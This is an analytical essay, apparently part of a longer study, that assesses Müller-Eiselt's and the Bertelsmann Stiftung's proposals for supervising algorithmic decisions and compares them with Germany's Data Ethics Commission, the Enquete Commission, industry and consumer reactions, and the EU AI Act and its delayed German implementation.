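Understanding varied widely with education. Among people with the highest school qualifications or a degree, 82 percent claimed at least a rough understanding, compared with 28 percent of those with only basic schooling. Since 2018 the share who knew little or nothing had fallen by about 15 percentage points in the better-educated group and by 7 in the other.

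Both surveys recorded people's own estimates of their knowledge, without testing it. Someone who feels fairly sure how algorithms work may still not know that they can ask a credit bureau for an explanation. The surveys also took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they are weak evidence of what Germans know today.

The survey answers are even less suited to measuring harm. In 2022, 10 percent said a computer's decision had put them at a disadvantage, 11 percent knew someone to whom this had happened, 63 percent said neither, and 17 percent were undecided. Overdiek and Petersen nevertheless assert that nearly everyone has been at a disadvantage at some point, if only by paying a higher price online because of their search history. They may be right, but the survey cannot show it, because someone like the nurse, who blames her salary rather than a computer's decision, would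 have answered "neither".

The 2018 survey supports one of Müller-Eiselt's ideas rather well. People who knew roughly how algorithms work agreed more often with both favourable and critical statements about them, and they were slightly more supportive of most of the proposed controls. So teaching people about algorithms is unlikely to make them stop asking for oversight.

### Schools, officials and programmers

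In his 2020 lecture, Müller-Eiselt proposed adding algorithms to school curricula, creating a federal centre for algorithmic competence, building knowledge within the state and developing professional ethics for programmers and others. He also wanted public consultations on where and for what goals algorithms are used.

Teaching about algorithms in schools would miss most of the people who know least about them. In 2022 only 42 percent of those aged 60 and over said they understood algorithms at least roughly, compared with more than two thirds of younger people. It would be quicker to reduce what people need to know than to teach them. If every rejection letter stated that a program had been involved, which data counted most and where to complain, people who had never heard the word "algorithm" could use their rights.

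The purpose of the competence agency is less clear. His slide calls it a "Bundeszentrale", a name that recalls the Federal Agency for Civic Education, which informs citizens. The slide also lists the state's own knowledge as a separate item. In the foundation's summary of the book, however, the agency's job is to build skills quickly throughout the public administration. Informing citizens and training officials are both useful, but they need different staff, such as teachers who can explain to a school class what a score is and statisticians who can help an anti-discrimination office tell whether a score is biased.

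The administrative version could also create a conflict of interest. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt want a state that regulates algorithms well and also uses them for the common good. If one agency helped a welfare office choose a program and later advised the authority examining complaints about it, the agency would be judging its own advice. Using separate teams and publishing the advice would both help.

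The Algo.Rules address professional ethics. The foundation drew up these nine voluntary rules with iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank. In the lecture, Müller-Eiselt addresses them to everyone involved in a system, from those who set its goals and collect its data to those who program, test and use it. The rules require that a person or organisation always be responsible for the system's effects. Its operators must document its goals and expected effects before use, label it, keep its decisions comprehensible and review its effects regularly. The last rule, on complaints, requires a way to explain and report decisions that are questionable or infringe someone's rights.

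The rules cover the four conditions quite well, with one important gap. The complaints rule, as it appears on his slide, requires that people can report a bad decision, but it does not require anyone to correct it. A bank could explain the nurse's rejection, accept her complaint and leave the rejection in place without breaking the rule.

The more general objection is that voluntary guidelines change little. Its proponents include Veronika Thiel, who has written on the subject for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. The companies most likely to follow such rules are those that would have behaved decently anyway. A lender that labels and explains its decisions also faces more complaints than a competitor that does not. Medicine, the usual model for professional ethics, is of limited help as a comparison, because a doctor who seriously violates professional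 duties can lose the right to practise, while a programmer needs no licence.

Müller-Eiselt can reply that he never offered ethics as a replacement for law. He lists state control separately in his lecture, and in their 2020 paper he and Hustedt call for both legal rules and measures beyond them. This answers the objection as it applies to his own programme, though companies may still cite the voluntary part when they lobby against the binding part. The Algo.Rules could also become binding without a new law. He wants the state to set suitable criteria when it buys software, and a city that wrote the rules into its contracts could refuse to pay a supplier who ignored them.

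### Who watches and who complains

Someone also has to notice when a system treats many people badly. A nurse rejected by a bank's model may get a good explanation of her own case and still not know whether the model rejects nurses unusually often. Müller-Eiselt gives much of this work to civil society, meaning associations, charities and foundations.

He made this case with two members of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the think tank now called interface. In *Digitalisierung braucht Engagement* ("Digitalisation needs commitment"), Beining, Müller-Eiselt and Wohlfarth (2017) asked whether civil society was "a sleeping giant". Small groups that knew about digital policy relied on volunteers and short-term project money, and some promising ones had to give up. Large charities had more money but lacked expertise, and often treated digital technology only as a tool for their own work.

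In *Digitalisierung braucht zivilgesellschaftliches Engagement!* ("Digitalisation needs civic engagement!"), Müller-Eiselt (2018) repeated the recommendations as sole author. He wanted to reform the law on charitable purposes, criticised public funding for going mainly to companies and complained that the government's annual digital summit took place largely without civil society. A later Bertelsmann Stiftung paper made the same complaint about digital policy in general.

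The foundation also helped to pay for such work. With AlgorithmWatch, it published two editions of *Automating Society*, in 2019 and 2020, which collected examples of automated decisions from across Europe. It also supported UNDING, a platform for people who want to act against misleading or discriminatory automated decisions. According to Jones (2022), by November 2021, 119 civil society organisations were jointly demanding that the AI Act put fundamental rights first, with AlgorithmWatch among the leading German groups.

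It is less clear who should pay for scrutiny year after year. Foundations can change their priorities, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung ended its "Ethics of Algorithms" project in 2022. The foundation also holds most of the shares in Bertelsmann, which could be awkward if a group it supported wanted to investigate the media business. Public money has a similar drawback when the program being examined belongs to a public authority.

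A levy on operators, distributed by an independent board, might be better, but it would have to be large enough. Five cents on each of two million job applications a year would raise 100,000 euros, roughly the cost of one experienced analyst.

Legal standing is a separate problem. Under the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice confirmed that member states may also let consumer associations sue over data protection breaches without authorisation from any particular person. Since October 2023, qualified associations in Germany have been able to claim compensation for many consumers at once. The AI Act extends the EU's system of collective actions to breaches of the Act.

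This suits rejected borrowers fairly well. If 500 of them passed their explanations to one association, it could look for a pattern that no single applicant would see. But these collective actions are designed for disputes between consumers and businesses, so they suit job applicants poorly. Someone whose benefits a welfare office has wrongly cut is not a consumer.

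## How his proposals compare with the German commissions and EU law

While Müller-Eiselt was giving his talks, three official bodies were working on the same questions. The German government appointed the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018, and that summer the Bundestag set up its Enquete Commission on AI, made up of members of parliament and outside experts. The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. Many of their ideas resemble his, but that does not show that he influenced them.

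The slides of his lecture of 18 February 2020 mention none of the three. The White Paper's absence is unsurprising because it came out a day later, but the Data Ethics Commission had reported four months before. His name is also absent from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), which lists the members of the Enquete Commission's project groups.

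However, some of the people around him took part in the German commissions. Martini sat on the Data Ethics Commission and also wrote a legal study for the foundation, which appeared in January 2020. Zweig was a deputy member of the Enquete Commission's group on AI and the state, and the foundation had published a risk matrix that she developed with her colleague Krafft. The foundation could have influenced the commissions, the commissions could have influenced the foundation, or both could have drawn on the same debate. The clearest direct contact is the foundation's reply to the White Paper.

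### The Data Ethics Commission's five levels

The commission presented its report on 23 October 2019. The report has 240 pages and 75 recommendations, according to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, a collection of researchers' reactions. Like Müller-Eiselt, the commission considered algorithmic systems in general and treated AI as only one kind. It also wanted to judge the whole process, from the training data to the correction of errors, including the people involved.

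In its official summary, Germany's Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) measures a system's potential for harm by the likelihood and severity of that harm. Severity depends partly on which rights are at stake and how many people the system affects. The operator's market power can also matter. Three of Müller-Eiselt's four factors therefore have a close counterpart. The fourth, participation, is among the commission's general principles but is not a separate test.

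The commission then sorts systems into five levels:

1. Systems with little or no potential for harm need no special rules.
2. Systems with some potential for harm may need checks after the fact, and their operators should publish a risk assessment.
3. Where harm is regular or clear, the state may also require approval before use.
4. Where the potential is considerable, authorities may also monitor the system continuously through a live connection.
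5. Where it is unacceptable, the state should ban the system wholly or in part.

In his lecture, Müller-Eiselt lists control before, during and after use but doesn't explain which systems need which kind. The commission's scheme ties each kind to a level, with checks after use beginning at level 2, approval before use at level 3 and constant monitoring at level 4.

Müller-Eiselt and the commission have similar views on supervision. The commission wants to give the work mainly to authorities that already know a sector, and to create new ones only where necessary. It also proposes a national competence centre for algorithmic systems, with a narrower job than Müller-Eiselt's competence agency. The centre would help supervisors check whether systems comply with the law, but it would not advise public offices on which programs to buy, so it would be less likely to judge its own advice.

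The commission goes further on access than Müller-Eiselt, who relies on neutral experts. In some sectors it would let journalists and researchers obtain information about systems that do not affect them personally. For high-risk systems run by the state, it also considers an unconditional right to information.

The biggest difference is over whether algorithms need a general law. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt reject a separate algorithm law and want to add to existing laws instead. The commission wants an EU regulation that sets common principles for all algorithmic systems, with more specific rules for each sector. One legal researcher quoted by the Science Media Center welcomed the idea but warned that such a law might remain very abstract.

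He has a point, because "avoid unfair results" gives a bank very little guidance on its credit model. But the commission's approach seems better for hiring, because a general law applies from the start even though no existing authority is clearly responsible for hiring.

### Too much regulation or too little action?

Bitkom (2019), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected on the day the report came out, accusing the commission of placing almost all algorithms under general suspicion. It argued that assessing every algorithm would be unnecessary and impossible, and that existing law on contracts, discrimination, liability and data protection should be enough in most cases.

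In a longer statement, Bitkom (2020) complained that the commission saw a potential for harm even in a drinks machine. This is a weak example, because the commission had used the machine to illustrate level 1, where it wants no special rules. Bitkom also wrote that the commission seemed to ignore how likely harm was, although likelihood is half of the commission's definition.

Bitkom makes a stronger point when it asks where level 1 ends. The commission put online prices that change with supply and demand at level 2, even if every customer sees the same price, because they might hide discrimination. If a shop needs a published risk assessment for that, much ordinary software will need one too. It is also hard to tell "clear" harm at level 3 from "considerable" harm at level 4, and a company would want to know which applies before it spends money on an approval procedure.

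Bitkom also argues that one should compare a program with what happens without it, and Müller-Eiselt would probably agree. A hiring program that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten may still be better than a personnel officer who rejects two. The comparison can justify using the program, but the applicants it wrongly rejects still need a way to complain.

Bitkom instead suggests sorting uses into three groups. The law would expressly allow harmless uses and ban clearly dangerous ones. Everything in between would be legal with suitable safeguards, and would be treated like a harmless use if the operator followed an industry code of conduct. This is simple, but nearly all of Müller-Eiselt's examples fall in the middle group, so a lender could escape special control by signing a code that lenders had written.

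Like Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, Bitkom wants rules for individual sectors, so it is closer to them on the general law than the Data Ethics Commission is. But Bitkom disagrees with them about how strict those rules should be.

The consumer federation vzbv had the opposite complaint. Its *Evaluierung* (2020), published six months after the report, examined what the government and the European Commission had done about ten of the recommendations. vzbv judged that they had partly implemented two, barely implemented five and not implemented three. The three not implemented were individual explanations, published risk assessments and the competence centre.

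Six months is a short time, and vzbv was not a neutral judge because it had a seat on the commission. By its own account, most of the ten also needed EU legislation. The federal government could have set up the competence centre without any, so the bad mark is most telling there. In a further review, vzbv (2021) found that the government was still not actively seeking stricter rules for profiling and scoring.

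### The Enquete Commission

The Enquete Commission had 38 members, half from parliament, and delivered a report of about 800 pages in October 2020. On supervision, it broadly favoured rules that become stricter with risk and preferred to build on the authorities already responsible for each sector. It also wanted public bodies to be open about the AI they use and to develop their own expertise. These positions are compatible with Müller-Eiselt's programme, but many people were recommending the same things by then.

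Members attached dissenting opinions to the report, so a given recommendation may not have had the whole commission's support. The Data Ethics Commission had agreed on a single text without dissenting opinions, which a media lawyer quoted by the Science Media Center considered remarkable for such a mixed group. Agreement is harder for a parliamentary commission because its members belong to competing parties. Its disagreements may be a better guide to what the Bundestag would pass.

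The report was so long that readers could also choose what to emphasise. Bitkom (2020) praised it as a work of reference while rejecting separate AI regulation. Susanne Dehmel, one of the association's executives, had sat on the commission, so Bitkom was partly praising its own work. INPUT Consulting published the passages that Lothar Schröder, an expert appointed by the Social Democrats, and his circle thought most important. vzbv said that many recommendations would help consumers.

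### The foundation's reply to the White Paper

The Bertelsmann Stiftung sent its reply to the European Commission on 10 June 2020. The reply lists the foundation's "Ethics of Algorithms" project as the author, and Carla Hustedt and Müller-Eiselt only as contacts. Neither the reply nor the blog version is signed. Müller-Eiselt headed the programme responsible for the project and presumably approved the text, but it is better evidence of the foundation's position than of his own.

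The White Paper proposed strict duties mainly for AI that was high-risk in both its sector and its use. Recruitment and remote biometric identification would have counted as high-risk in any sector, but most other AI would have been exempt. vzbv had already criticised this approach for having only two categories, and the foundation also thought that a list of sectors would miss important cases. The foundation recommended four or five classes, using Krafft and Zweig's matrix.

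The matrix classifies systems by how much harm they could do to individuals and society and by how dependent people are on them. A program that recommends films scores low on both, because a bad film only wastes an evening and viewers can use other services. A program that calculates unemployment benefits scores high on both, because a mistake can leave someone unable to pay the rent and claimants can't go to another welfare office. Dependence is lower if an official can overrule the program in practice. Dependence is a clearer way to treat what Müller-Eiselt calls market structure, and it also covers public authorities, which have no market.

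Other parts of the reply are more specific than anything in his lecture. The foundation wanted a public register of important systems used by the state, listing their goals and impact assessment results. Suppliers to the state would have to waive trade secrecy claims that prevented a full audit. In discrimination cases, the seller of a system might have to prove that it was fair, instead of the affected person having to prove that it was unfair. The foundation also wanted supervisors to hear from affected communities, because testing one program cannot reveal harm that arises from several programs together.

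The reply is hard to reconcile with the book's rejection of an algorithm law, because the foundation welcomed a single European approach and wanted to ban systems in the highest class. A law that sorts all algorithmic decisions into classes is in effect a general algorithm law, even if Dräger and Müller-Eiselt opposed only rules about the technology as such and the foundation wanted rules based on its effects. The foundation seems to have moved towards the Data Ethics Commission's position, but the paper is unsigned, so it does not show whether Müller-Eiselt had changed his mind.

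### What the AI Act adopted

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024. The University of Vienna's *Data Ethics Commission under scrutiny* (2024) reports that Christiane Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the Data Ethics Commission, thinks EU lawmakers based their work on the commission's. She has an interest in thinking so, but the Act's general structure is certainly similar to the commission's proposals. The Act bans some practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, requires openness about certain others, such as chatbots, and leaves most AI alone. It has separate rules for general-purpose models.

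| Demand | Who made it | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Control graded by risk | Müller-Eiselt, with four factors | Strict duties for listed uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring |
| Supervision by existing authorities | Dräger and Müller-Eiselt | Existing supervisors for many products and for banks; member states choose the others |
| Public registration | Bertelsmann Stiftung, for important state systems | An EU database of most listed high-risk systems, public and private; entries on policing and migration are not public |
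| State expertise | Müller-Eiselt, with a competence agency | Supervisors must have enough staff who understand AI; no agency for the whole administration |

The match is less close than it looks in the table. The Act mostly classifies systems by their use. If a giant retailer and a family bakery both use AI to rank job applicants, both systems are normally high-risk, although the retailer's affects thousands of times more people. Reach, dependence and unequal power are criteria in the Act for adding new uses to the high-risk list, but they do not determine how strictly an authority checks a particular product. Müller-Eiselt's scheme would treat the bakery more leniently than the Act does, and perhaps the retailer more severely.

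The Act is also narrower than he, the foundation and the Data Ethics Commission wanted. It generally does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as a fixed points table for benefits. The foundation's first recommendation in 2020 was to include them.

The foundation asked only for a register of state systems, but the EU database also covers private ones. Each entry must describe the system's intended purpose, which comes close to the statement Müller-Eiselt compared to a package leaflet.

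But for most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, no neutral expert has to test that statement before the system goes on sale. The maker checks its own system and declares that it meets the requirements, and the authorities can inspect it later. This is much weaker than the approval procedure the Data Ethics Commission suggested for level 3, and it has little in common with drug approval. It is cheaper and faster, which matters to small firms, but its effectiveness depends on whether the supervisors have enough staff to inspect the systems.

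### Germany's supervisors and the delay

Member states had to name their supervisors by August 2025, and Germany was late. A motion in the Bundestag, summarised in a Bundestag paper, criticised the government for partly missing the deadline and demanded enough staff for supervision.

The government's bill gives the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, energy and post. Authorities that already check particular products keep responsibility for them, and the financial supervisor BaFin handles AI in finance. The bill also sets up a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to help the other authorities, roughly as the Data Ethics Commission asked in 2019.

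For banks and medical devices, this follows Müller-Eiselt's preference for supervisors who know the field. It does so only in form for hiring, because the Bundesnetzagentur is an existing authority but specializes in areas such as power lines and mobile networks and has no particular experience with job applicants. Still, someone would at last be responsible for hiring programs, and teaching an established regulator about recruitment is probably easier than building a new one.

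Supervising the state's own systems is more delicate, because a federal agency may find it awkward to stop a program that a federal ministry wants. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch told the Bundestag's digital committee that these systems need independent and competent supervision, and she made this her first recommendation in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* ("The national implementation of the European AI regulation") (Sombetzki, 2026). A committee report of the Deutscher Bundestag (2026) also records a call for the state to set an example with transparent systems and clear risk assessments.

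An amendment to the bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, would require the government to evaluate the new structure within 18 months of the law taking effect, including how well the authorities work together. This is sensible, since a hiring program can concern several authorities at once.

But there may be little to evaluate that early, because the Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay can argue that companies need technical standards before they can comply, and that the authorities are hardly ready either.

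In 2025, two years after Müller-Eiselt left, the Bertelsmann Stiftung published a paper on simplifying the AI Act, so it represents the foundation's later position and not his. Simplifying the Act is also different from postponing it. If two laws require the same test, removing the duplicate requirement only reduces a company's paperwork, whereas a delay also removes the protection for as long as it lasts.

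If a program rejects an applicant in December 2026, the applicant can rely on data protection and equal treatment law, but the program's maker does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for data quality, records and human oversight. Even after December 2027, a private employer can keep using a program that was already on the market, and these requirements will not apply to that program until its maker significantly changes the design.
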